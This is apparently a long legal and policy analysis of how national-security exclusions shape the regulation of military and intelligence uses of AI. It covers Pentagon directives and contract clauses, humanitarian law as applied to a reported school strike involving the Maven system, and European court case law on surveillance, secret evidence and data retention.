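American rules on autonomous weapons are older and more specific. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. If the algorithms, targets or intended environment later change substantially, the approval process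 starts over.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that an earlier edition did not require a "human in the loop", and the 2023 edition kept the same basic standard of judgment. The directive exempts several types of weapon from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast for people to respond to. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the revision did not adequately address the ethical and legal concerns. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the reviews work, because officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had been through one (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

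The directive's most important limit for AI is that it does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that sifts surveillance data and proposes targets to an officer can shape a strike without being a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating a chain of such software as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with annual reviews after that.

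The Pentagon is also changing its contracts. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that gave its procurement chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The strategy also calls for models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) takes this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general.

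The clause removes a private layer of restraint, though it does not legalize anything. Commercial AI developers publish usage policies, and a developer whose policy forbade mass surveillance of citizens, for example, could refuse to support it even where the law was unclear. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which ended up in court, was about limits of this kind. The government has a good argument that elected officials and the laws they pass should decide what an army may do, and that it is odd to give a software vendor a veto. But the argument depends on the strength of the remaining law, much of which is policy that the executive can rewrite.

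The same strategy creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", and it instructs the department to treat slow adoption as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. A departmental directive is a non-statutory requirement, so the board could waive it. This makes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 more significant. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would write the human judgment standard into statute, which the board could not waive.

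### What humanitarian law requires anyway

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever technology the attacker uses, and exclusions in AI laws do not affect it. Its central rule, distinction, allows forces to attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. A school is a civilian object unless the enemy is using it for military purposes. The law also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Lawyers call this proportionality too, but it is a different test from the one human rights courts use. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

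Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty that applies before any fighting. A state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the basic rules on targeting as customary law and reviews weapons under its own policy. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates the legal review of autonomous weapons that need senior approval.

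These duties require states to achieve an outcome but don't specify how to engineer it. Humanitarian law sets no error rate for a system that classifies buildings and no minimum time for an officer to examine a machine's suggestion. Article 36 does not require an independent reviewer or a published result, and lawyers dispute whether targeting software that fires nothing is a "means or method of warfare". The article also doesn't specify when an update turns a reviewed system into a new one. This last gap was a minor problem when weapons changed slowly. But the Pentagon's January strategy calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and a legal review of the version before last may not reveal much about the one an officer is using.

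States also have not agreed on how much human control the law requires. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, the American standard is appropriate levels of human judgment, while NATO calls for judgment, care and clear human responsibility. Britain's defence ministry uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another. An operator who approves each target after a few seconds might meet some of these standards but not others.

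Attempts to settle such questions by political declaration are losing support. At the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, governments meet to agree on non-binding principles. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and called for risk assessments, testing and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not endorse it. Full endorsement would have given the phrase "everything feasible" some agreed meaning, even without creating a legal duty.

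### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab. Published death tolls differ, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), in Newsweek, puts the number of children killed at about 120. It also reports that Maven, a Palantir system that combines surveillance data and helps officers select targets, had helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

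Whether AI contributed to this strike is disputed. American officials quoted in the press blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

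These accounts can all be true. If an old record listed the building as military, software that displayed the record accurately would have worked as designed, and an officer with a paper file could have made the same mistake. AI would still matter if it moved targets along faster than people could check them. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long each check took, because many people work in parallel and planners prepare many targets long before a war starts. To settle the question, an investigator would need to know what Maven displayed about the building, how old the underlying image was, who looked at it and for how long, and what happened to the warnings.

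Several sets of rules were in existence that day, and they applied very unevenly.

| Rules | Position on 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe Convention | Not in force; excludes defence in any case |
| American framework of October 2024 | Not yet rescinded; restricted AI estimates of civilian casualties |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force for weapons; does not apply to software that is not a weapon system |
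| "Any lawful use" clause | Ordered in January; the Pentagon had until July to add it to contracts |
| Humanitarian law | Applied in full |

The Trump administration did not rescind the Biden framework in the second row until June, so at the time of the Minab strike its requirements for rigorous testing and trained oversight still applied, on paper, to any AI that estimated civilian harm or the presence of civilians. Nobody has shown publicly whether Maven made such estimates for the strike, or whether the Pentagon was still following the framework by then, seven weeks after telling its staff to bring all AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

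Directive 3000.09 probably had little bearing on Maven, if a human did approve the target. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* links the fight over updating the directive to the use of AI in operations such as those in Iran, and reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it. That description is roughly accurate for targeting software but too broad for weapons, which the directive subjects to realistic testing whether or not they contain AI.

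That leaves humanitarian law, under which the legal question is whether the people who planned the strike did everything feasible to verify the target, whether or not they used AI. If current imagery was available and would have shown a school, failing to look at it is hard to defend, and ignoring a warning is worse. Reliance on software would not excuse the failure, because the duty belongs to the planners, but it could make individual guilt harder to prove. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an officer who trusted a system that their superiors had approved may have made an honest mistake.

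The Pentagon is best placed to investigate the strike because it has the records, but it is also the suspect. It had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Its inspector general could examine the strike, and Congress could demand documents. The families are unlikely to succeed in American courts, because federal law bars damages claims against the government over wartime combat activities. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, although Iran could accept its jurisdiction by declaration. United Nations investigators can interview witnesses if Iran lets them in, but they have no power to obtain Maven's logs.

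At least one demanding body of law therefore covered the strike itself from planning to impact, and critics who call the exempted space unregulated are wrong on that point. They are closer to right about the software, because no binding public rule required anyone outside the Pentagon to check, before the war, how Maven handled old data or how its operators behaved under time pressure. The other law cited in reply consists mostly of rules on the decision to attack and internal policies that a president or a defence secretary can withdraw. Humanitarian law does not cover an intelligence service that uses AI on its own population in peacetime. In Europe, the main outside limit on that use is the European Convention on Human Rights.

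## How does the European Court of Human Rights defer to states and still review them?

The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. An intelligence service that runs live face recognition outside the AI Act must still respect the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention, and Verfassungsblog points out that its government remains liable if the system violates human rights. The government can limit certain rights for security reasons, but it has to show that those reasons are good enough.

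Under Article 8, a measure that interferes with private life must be in accordance with the law, pursue a legitimate aim such as national security, and be "necessary in a democratic society". To meet the first condition, people must be able to find the law and understand from it when the state may act against them. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on mass surveillance, says how this applies to secret surveillance. The law must describe the circumstances and conditions in which surveillance can happen, but it need not give people enough warning to change their behaviour before the authorities start listening.

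Governments rarely lose because the Court finds their aim illegitimate. Necessity is harder to show, since the measure must answer a "pressing social need" and be proportionate. When people challenge a surveillance law itself, the Court examines legality and necessity together and looks mainly at whether the law contains adequate safeguards against abuse.

Some rights allow fewer exceptions. The right to liberty permits detention only on a closed list of grounds, which does not include national security. The ban on torture and inhuman treatment has no exceptions.

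### What widens or narrows the margin

The Court defers to states by leaving them a margin of appreciation. A national security aim usually widens that margin, but the right at stake and the gravity of the interference also matter. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the Court balanced the state's security interest against the seriousness of its interference with Leander's private life. It found the margin wide partly because he had lost access only to certain public jobs and could otherwise live as he chose.

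Agreement among European states narrows the margin of appreciation. In S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom (2008), the Court ruled against the indefinite storage of DNA and fingerprints from people who had not been convicted, a practice almost no other European country followed. The judges added that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. This precedent would make it harder for a government to claim more latitude because its security services were the first to adopt an AI system.

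Strong domestic safeguards work in the state's favour. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court accepted that a state may authorise surveillance on fairly broad grounds if the rest of the system contains enough safeguards to compensate. Much of the Court's case law on security is about what those safeguards must be.

### Klass and Leander: two wins for governments

The line of cases begins with *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). Five German lawyers challenged a statute that let the authorities open mail and tap telephones without telling the person concerned, and that excluded the courts from the process. The German government told the Court that it had never tapped any of the five. The Court heard the case anyway, because otherwise a state could escape review by keeping its surveillance secret.

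The court ruled for Germany. The judges accepted that espionage and terrorism made some secret surveillance necessary, and said it was not for them to replace the national authorities' view of the best policy with their own. But they held that the state's discretion had limits, because a surveillance law could end up "undermining or even destroying democracy on the ground of defending it". They required "adequate and effective guarantees against abuse".

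The German statute had many safeguards. Officials needed factual grounds for suspecting a particular person of a serious crime, and had to show that other methods would be hopeless or considerably harder. A minister authorized surveillance on written application, for three months at a time. An official qualified to be a judge examined the results first and destroyed anything irrelevant. A board of five members of parliament, including opposition members, received reports, and an independent commission could order the minister to end the surveillance. The Court thought supervision by a judge would be preferable in principle, but found the board and commission independent and powerful enough. It also noted that the statute did not allow exploratory or general surveillance, which looks more significant now than it did in 1978.

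Nine years later the Court found no breach of Article 8 in a case brought by Torsten Leander, even though the safeguards were weaker. Leander, a carpenter, had started work at a naval museum in Karlskrona, Sweden, in August 1979. Within weeks the museum sent him home because he had failed a security check based on a secret police file he was not allowed to see or answer. Sweden cited twelve safeguards. The Court put particular weight on supervision by an ombudsman and on the members of parliament who sat on the police board, each of whom could veto the release of information. It also relied on a Swedish rule against registering anyone merely for a political opinion.

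Leander's file came out in 1997. According to *Sweden*, a piece by the civil liberties group Statewatch, it showed that the police had registered him merely for his political opinions and that the government had misled the Court. The claim that the government misled the Court comes from Leander's side of the dispute. But the government conceded that there had never been grounds to call him a security risk, and paid him 400,000 kronor. The veto, the ombudsman and the rule on political opinions were all in place, but none of them stopped the error. The case is the best evidence that a court reviewing a system of safeguards should also look at the file.

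### Chahal and A and Others: limits on what security can justify

Britain wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist, to India because it considered him a threat to national security. He said he would face torture there. The British government argued that judges should weigh the risk to him against the danger he posed, especially where the risk was open to doubt. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the Court refused to weigh the two. The ban on torture applies whatever a person has done, so the Court did not need to examine the government's "untested, but no doubt bona fide" allegations against him.

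The Court then assessed conditions in India for itself. The judges accepted that the Indian government had given its assurances about Chahal's safety in good faith, but doubted that it could control the Punjab police. This full reassessment was at the opposite end of the scale of deference from Leander.

The Court also found that Chahal had been unable to challenge his detention properly, because the British courts could not see the security evidence. It accepted that some evidence may have to stay confidential, but not that ministers could avoid effective judicial control by invoking national security. Britain responded by creating a commission that could hear secret evidence, with security-cleared special advocates to represent the detainee's interests. (Britain did win one point, on the length of Chahal's detention while the deportation case was running.)

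After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain suspected some foreign nationals of terrorism but, because of Chahal, could not deport them to countries that might torture them. It therefore derogated from the right to liberty under the emergency power in Article 15 and detained them indefinitely without charge. In A and Others v. the United Kingdom (2009), the Court gave the government wide discretion to decide whether an emergency existed. No other European state had derogated after the attacks, but the judges said that each government is responsible for its own population's safety and did not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

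The Court deferred much less to the government on its response to the threat. The detention power applied only to foreigners, although British citizens posed the same kind of threat, so the Court found it discriminatory and disproportionate. On secret evidence, it held that detainees must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions. It found a violation for four of the men because the allegations disclosed to them were too general or lacked the crucial link to terrorism.

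The British government had also complained that its own highest court, which had ruled against the detentions, should have allowed it a wider margin. The Strasbourg judges rejected this because the margin of appreciation governs relations between an international court and a state, so a national court cannot simply use it as a reason to defer to its own ministers. The same objection would apply to anyone citing Strasbourg's deference in a domestic case about AI.

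### Zakharov: a warrant that nobody had to show

Roman Zakharov, a Russian magazine editor, complained that mobile phone companies had to install equipment giving the security services direct access to all calls. Russian law required a court order for interception. But the services did not have to show the order to the phone company, and the rules barred the equipment from logging what they intercepted, so in practice nobody outside the services could tell whether an order existed.

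In Roman Zakharov v. Russia (2015), the Court ruled against the state. It found that judges authorised interceptions without checking for reasonable suspicion, that the prosecutors supervising interception were not independent enough, and that people had almost no way of finding out they had been targets. Zakharov could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls, but the Court did not require him to.

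The Court later summarised what a law on targeted interception must define under this case law: the offences that can justify it, whose communications can be intercepted, how long it can last, how officials examine and store the material, what precautions they take when sharing it, and when they must erase it. Zakharov confirmed that the list also applies to interception for national security. The judgment matters for AI mainly because of the missing logs. An agency with unrestricted access to a face recognition network could follow every written rule, but without logs an inspector could not verify that it had.

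### Big Brother Watch: whether to intercept, and how

In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was tapping fibre-optic cables and storing huge volumes of data. Campaign groups and journalists brought three cases, which the Court's Grand Chamber of seventeen judges decided together in May 2021.

Bulk interception starts with communications channels rather than a suspect. GCHQ chose the channels most likely to contain foreign communications of interest from the roughly 100,000 that carry the world's internet traffic. Computers compared the traffic against search terms called "selectors". A "strong" selector is something like a known person's email address. One system discarded everything that did not match a strong selector. Another ran more complex searches and produced an index, and analysts could open only the items on it.

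The Court divided the process into four stages: collecting the data, applying selectors, having an analyst examine the material, and keeping, using or sharing the results. It held that Article 8 applies at each stage, rejecting Britain's argument that there was no meaningful loss of privacy until someone selected a message for examination. The intrusion grows with each stage, and the need for safeguards is greatest at the end.

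The parties wanted different standards. The campaign group Article 19 argued that only targeted surveillance, based on reasonable suspicion and authorised by a judge, could be lawful. Norway's government asked for a wide margin of appreciation and no absolute requirements, because hostile actors change their devices and identities faster than a service can track them. The Dutch government said that having to justify search terms in advance would seriously restrict the method.

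The Court split the question. Whether to run bulk interception at all falls within a state's margin, which is wide. "In operating such a system", however, the margin "must be narrower", and safeguards have to cover the whole process from beginning to end. Officials must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and there must be supervision during it and independent review afterwards. The authorising body does not have to be a court, but it must be independent of the executive. (The division can also run the other way. In its 2024 climate judgment KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court left states less room over the goal than over the means.)

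Eight matters then decide whether the domestic law is good enough. The table gives the Court's findings on the British system.

| What the law must define | Finding on Britain |
|---|---|
| Grounds for authorising interception | Broad, but acceptable with enough other safeguards |
| Circumstances in which the state may intercept a person's communications | Clear enough |
| Procedure for authorisation | Defective: a minister issued the warrants, and they did not cover selectors |
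| Procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Adequate, except for selectors and vague certificates on what analysts could read |
| Precautions when sharing material with others | Adequate |
| Limits on duration and storage, and rules on deletion | Adequate, though the actual storage periods should have been public |
| Supervision by an independent authority | Effective |
| Independent review afterwards | Robust |

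Britain did well on most of this list. The staff of its interception commissioner, a former senior judge, inspected 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61 per cent of the number in force at the end of the year. They could read analysts' recorded reasons for each new selector, interview the analysts and make recommendations that agencies had to answer within two months. Anyone who suspected surveillance could complain without proof to a special tribunal, which could see secret documents, cancel warrants and order the destruction of records.

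It still lost unanimously, because of three defects that the Court called fundamental. No body independent of the executive authorised the interception. The warrant applications did not identify even the categories of selectors. When an analyst added a selector linked to an individual, nobody else in the agency had to approve it first. The Court accepted that listing every selector in advance might be impossible, so it asked only for categories. It found that good supervision later did not make up for the missing controls at the start.

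The Court also found that Britain gave confidential journalistic material too little protection, and that its system for obtaining data from phone and internet companies was unlawful. But it voted twelve to five to uphold Britain's rules for requesting intelligence from foreign services, according to the Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

An AI system would fit some of these requirements easily. A watchlist entry in a face recognition system works much like a strong selector, so a second official could approve it before the search runs. A request in ordinary language, such as one to find people who seem likely to become violent, fits the requirements less easily because it identifies nobody beforehand and the model's associations determine who comes up. An independent body could approve that category of search and still know very little about whom it would affect.

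The four stages are also based on the assumption that machines filter messages for people to read. A language model can translate and summarise every intercepted message before an analyst opens one, which would move much of the intrusion to an earlier stage. A challenger could cite the Court's view that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards, and a government would reply that no person had seen the messages. No Strasbourg judgment appears to have settled this question. Under one of the British safeguards, analysts had to view a communication before anyone could base an intelligence report on it. That requirement would become much more important if language models processed the messages first.

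### Face recognition and the newest judgments

The Court's closest case on AI is *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin travelled alone and peacefully on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. According to the Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia*, police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram during routine monitoring. Glukhin said they used face recognition to identify him from the pictures and, days later, live face recognition to find and arrest him. Moscow had fitted more than 3,000 cameras with live face recognition in 2017.

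Glukhin could not prove that the software had led the police to him, since Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Court was willing to infer that it had, because the police had identified him very quickly and the government neither explicitly denied using the technology nor explained how else the police had found him. An agency's lack of records may therefore count against it.

The Court considered legality first, as it usually does, and strongly doubted that the Russian rules were clear enough, because they allowed the processing of biometric data in connection with any kind of judicial proceedings. It said that face recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards, and that the need is "even greater" for live use. It then considered necessity and found no pressing social need to use such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody.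 It held that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression.

Cocito (2024) reads the judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* as treating face recognition as highly intrusive without ruling it out, and as leaving police free to use it on protesters if detailed rules and safeguards are in place. That is right about the technology in general, but the finding on necessity goes further. Better rules would not have justified the Moscow police's use of it, because that use was out of proportion to a minor offence. The harder case would be an intelligence service looking for someone it suspects of planning an attack. The state's margin of appreciation would be wider, and the argument would probably move back to safeguards: who approved the watchlist, how long the service keeps images of passers-by, and who can inspect the logs.

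In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), the Court applied its surveillance principles by analogy to another secret method. Bulgaria's security agency could place officers inside private organisations, or among professionals such as journalists and accountants, on the decision of its own head. Until 2018 it had also needed the organisation's consent, but it dropped that condition partly because some organisations were unwilling to cooperate. An environmental association challenged the rules without showing that it had ever had such an officer among its members. The government replied that these officers were "agents on cover", who use no recording devices, rather than "agents under cover", who are governed by a stricter law. The Court unanimously found that the rules lacked minimum safeguards (Vassileva, 2026).

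The Court looked at what the agents could do to people's privacy, not at the label, so a government that described an AI system as "decision support" could expect similar treatment. This is an inference, because neither the Bulgarian case nor the year's other judgment on secret methods, which concerned Hungary, involved AI.

### Two opposite criticisms

Privacy campaigners say that the Court has made mass surveillance respectable. In *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally incompatible with human rights law*, the Human Rights Law Centre considers this the most significant effect of *Big Brother Watch* and quotes a dissenting judge's warning that the majority had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe".

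In 1978 the Court counted it in Germany's favour that the law did not allow general surveillance. By 2021 it accepted general surveillance as a policy choice, and a government could fix all three fundamental defects it found in the British system by adding an approval step. Britain had already replaced that system with one in which senior judges review warrants. None of the eight matters the Court examines concerns whether the surveillance works. This is a serious omission for AI, because a system could have an independent authoriser, good records and a complaints tribunal, and still flag the wrong people most of the time. A challenger would have to raise accuracy under the requirement to assess proportionality at each stage.

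The Court did, however, cite some independent evidence that bulk interception was necessary. Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation had examined a great deal of secret material and concluded that no alternative would be sufficient. This was better evidence than a minister's assurance. But the Court did not make such a review a condition, so another state could presumably claim the same wide margin without one. Requiring a review would answer much of the criticism without asking judges in Strasbourg to run intelligence policy.

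Governments make the opposite complaint, that judges who know little about intelligence work second-guess those who do it. The Hungarian case, *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), partly supports this. A police unit tested public employees, including doctors and child protection staff, by secretly staging situations in which they could behave corruptly. The European Court found a violation, even though an anti-corruption body of the Council of Europe had found that the tests helped to curb petty corruption and Hungary's constitutional court had approved them.

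The Court's reasons concerned safeguards, however, not tactics. The state could order the tests indiscriminately, and the people it tested could not see the information about them or complain to an independent body. By the Hungarian government's figures, 8,830 tests over ten years led to criminal or administrative proceedings in 137 cases, or about 1.6 per cent. In *Big Brother Watch*, similarly, the judges never asked GCHQ to defend a particular target or search term. The complaint is strongest against *Chahal*, where the Court replaced the government's assessment of the risk of torture in India with its own, but not the government's assessment of how dangerous Chahal was.

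Delay is a bigger practical problem than either criticism suggests. As *Allowing the Right Margin* explains, people must exhaust their remedies at home first, so the Court reviews what a state has already done. The first *Big Brother Watch* application arrived in September 2013, and the final judgment came nearly eight years later. After that long, an AI model could be several generations out of date. A ruling on its error rate would be of little use, but one on who must approve searches and keep records could still apply to later models.

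### Acts abroad and in war

The Convention protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", which mostly means its territory. In 2001 the Court declined to hear a case about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because bombing people did not bring them within the jurisdiction of the states responsible. Jurisdiction can extend abroad when a state has control on the ground. In Al-Skeini (2011), the Court held that Britain had to answer for civilians killed during its soldiers' security operations in Basra, where it had taken on some of the powers of a government.

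Fighting between armies is the hardest situation for the Court to review. In Georgia v. Russia (II) (2021), the Court found that Russia did not have jurisdiction over most of what happened during the five days of active hostilities in 2008, when neither side controlled the area. In July 2025, however, in the case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia, it held that Russia had exercised authority and control over the people affected by its attacks, because the attacks were extensive and planned in advance. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to a single air strike or a short campaign. The Court might still be unable to hear a case from a family whose relatives died because a European air force relied on a faulty AI target list, although humanitarian law would apply to the strike.

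The Court can review surveillance across borders more easily. In Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom (2023), Britain argued that it owed no Convention duties to two men living in the United States and Germany whose messages it might have intercepted. The Court disagreed, because the interception and searching would have taken place in Britain. By the same reasoning, an intelligence service in London that ran an AI model over the messages of someone living abroad would have to respect that person's privacy under Article 8.

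A state can also be responsible for what it lets an ally do on its territory. In July 2026, according to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers, the Court found Lithuania responsible for several violations against Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, whom the CIA had held at a secret site there for more than five months. Lithuania is a party to the Convention, although the United States is not. It is an open question whether a European government would be similarly responsible for a foreign intelligence service's AI system running in a local data centre. The answer would probably depend on what the government knew and could have prevented.

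## Can the EU's Court of Justice limit the AI Act's exclusion?

The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret EU law, including Article 2(3) of the AI Act. It could limit the exclusion by reading it narrowly, as it has done with similar exclusions in other laws, but it is less likely to strike the exclusion down. Its rulings on telecoms data may matter more to security services than anything it decides about the Act, because those rulings affect the data that AI systems run on.

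### What Article 4(2) leaves to the states

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Union to respect its members' essential state functions, including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security. It adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments have often read that sentence as placing national security outside the scope of EU law.

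In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), Italy argued that a question about secret evidence fell outside EU competence because it concerned state security. The Court rejected this argument, replying that "the mere fact that a decision concerns State security" cannot make EU law inapplicable. It cited an earlier case, which Italy had lost, about duty-free imports of equipment for both civil and military use.

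In the Court's view, each state decides what its security requires but must still comply with EU law when it acts in a field that EU law regulates. The wording of Article 4(2) gives this some support, because it lists law and order alongside national security as a state function, and nobody disputes that EU law can apply to the police. Governments can answer that the treaty gives national security its own sentence, and that the Court's reading leaves that sentence with little effect.

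### Two rulings on phone data

The Court applied this view to intelligence services in two judgments on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a 1984 British statute that let ministers secretly order phone and internet companies to hand over data in bulk to GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The practice became public in 2015, and the campaign group Privacy International challenged it. The British government argued that EU law did not apply because the agencies were protecting national security.

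*La Quadrature du Net* combined challenges from France and Belgium. French law made telecoms companies keep every customer's traffic and location data for a year. It also let the government order them to run programs, known in France as "black boxes", that automatically searched their networks for connections that might reveal a terrorist threat.

Both cases concerned the scope of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on the confidentiality of electronic communications. The Court distinguished between what a state does alone and what it makes companies do. If an intelligence service taps a cable with its own equipment and demands nothing from the operator, the directive does not apply, and the service is bound by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. If the state orders an operator to store, analyse or hand over data, the directive applies, because the operator is processing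 its customers' data in a business that EU law regulates. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds states only when they act within the scope of EU law, then applies too. The Court pointed out that the directive itself sets conditions under which states may restrict confidentiality for national security, which would be pointless if the directive covered no such restrictions.

The distinction makes little sense to the person whose calls are monitored, since a tapped cable can reveal as much as an operator's records. It also gives a well-equipped intelligence service a reason to collect data itself.

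The Court ruled entirely against Britain, holding that a state may not require operators to send everyone's data to its intelligence agencies, even for national security. It was more flexible on storage. The Court of Justice's press release on both judgments (2020) explains that EU law also rules out general and indiscriminate retention as a standing practice, but that a serious threat to national security can justify an exception. The government needs solid grounds for believing that the threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable. Its order to the operators must last no longer than strictly necessary, although it can renew the order if the threat persists. A court or an independent administrative body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision.

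The courts that had asked the questions applied the answers very differently. Belgium's constitutional court annulled the Belgian retention law in April 2021. In the same week the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that France faced a threat serious enough to justify general retention. It also let investigators of serious crime obtain the stored data through a separate type of order, a practice the Court of Justice ruled out a year later in an Irish case. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, accuses the Conseil d'État of distorting the Court of Justice's position.

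The French government issued a one-year retention order in October 2021 and then renewed it, so the time limit has not ended general retention in France. But the limit now requires the government to describe a current threat each time, and a challenger can ask a judge to review whether the description is true.

### What counts as national security

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as preventing and punishing any activity, including terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The Court wanted a definition because it ranks national security above the directive's other aims, including public security and the fight against serious crime, and lets states intrude further on privacy to protect it.

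Governments therefore have an incentive to stretch the national security label. In the Irish case, decided in April 2022, the European Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime as a threat to national security. The Court refused, because the risk of crime, however serious, is general and permanent. An intelligence service that used AI to look for drug traffickers would have difficulty meeting the Court's definition of national security.

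The Court first used its definition of national security to decide how far a state may restrict a right, whereas Article 2(3) of the AI Act concerns whether a law applies at all. But the Court has since applied much the same definition to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which also excludes national security activities. It would be surprising if the Court gave the term a different meaning in the AI Act.

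An Austrian case shows how narrowly the Court reads the GDPR's exclusion. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024), a committee of the Austrian parliament was investigating whether politicians had interfered with the country's counter-terrorism office. It published the full name of a witness online, although he worked undercover for a police street-crime unit and had asked it not to. When he complained, the Austrian courts had to decide whether the GDPR applied to an inquiry into a security agency.

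The Court held that the GDPR does in principle apply to the committee. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the Austrian case (2024), the exclusion covers state authorities' use of personal data in work meant to protect national security. Investigating a security agency did not appear to be work of that kind, though the Court left the final check to the Austrian judges. The GDPR also has an exception that lets a state pass a law limiting people's data rights where national security makes that necessary and proportionate, but the committee did not seem to have relied on such a law.

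By the same reasoning, the AI Act would probably apply to a parliamentary committee that used a language model to search an intelligence agency's files. Although the search would concern national security, its purpose would be to hold the agency to account.

Tech Policy Press argues that the Court's definition should serve as a "legal compass" for governments that cite national security to justify using AI. The definition is clear enough for this in cases at either extreme, but less helpful in those between. If a security service is watching a movement that it thinks could turn violent in a few years, for example, judges would have to decide how far ahead "foreseeable" extends.

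### Secret evidence

The court addressed Italy's argument about competence in the case of ZZ, who had French and Algerian nationality and had lived lawfully in Britain for 15 years with his British wife and their eight children. In 2006 Britain refused to let him back in, on public security grounds. He appealed to the special commission that hears secret evidence. The commission was satisfied that he had been involved with an Algerian armed group in the mid-1990s, but it gave its main reasons in a closed judgment that he could not read. In its open judgment, it conceded that the government had disclosed "little of the case against" him.

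The Court of Justice set out how a national court should handle such a claim of secrecy. The authority has to prove that disclosure would harm state security, and the judge must not presume that its reasons "exist and are valid". If the judge finds no such harm and the authority still refuses to disclose, the judge decides the case on the disclosed material alone. If disclosure would harm state security, the authority can withhold evidence, for instance to protect an informant's life or a method of investigation. But the person must learn the essence of the grounds "in any event", and the judge must consider whether the withheld evidence deserves less weight because the person could not challenge it.

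If an AI system had contributed to the decision, telling ZZ that software had rated him a high risk would hardly give him the essence of the grounds, because he could not contest a score without knowing what it was based on. Telling him that he had allegedly met a certain recruiter in a certain year would be enough, because he could contest that. The agency could probably keep the system's design secret as a method of investigation. But if nobody there could explain why the system had picked him, the agency would have a serious problem in court, regardless of the AI Act.

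ZZ could rely on the ruling because he was an EU citizen using his right of free movement under EU law. But if a French security service put a French citizen on a watchlist in France, using only data it had collected itself, he might have no EU right on which to base a case.

### Soldiers' working hours

Security exclusions can also be too broad when they cover a whole institution. B.K., a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army, did guard duty at his barracks for seven days without a break each month. The defence ministry counted eight hours a day as work and paid him 20 per cent of his basic salary for the rest. He sued for overtime under EU working-time rules. Those rules exclude public service activities, "such as the armed forces", whose special characteristics inevitably conflict with them.

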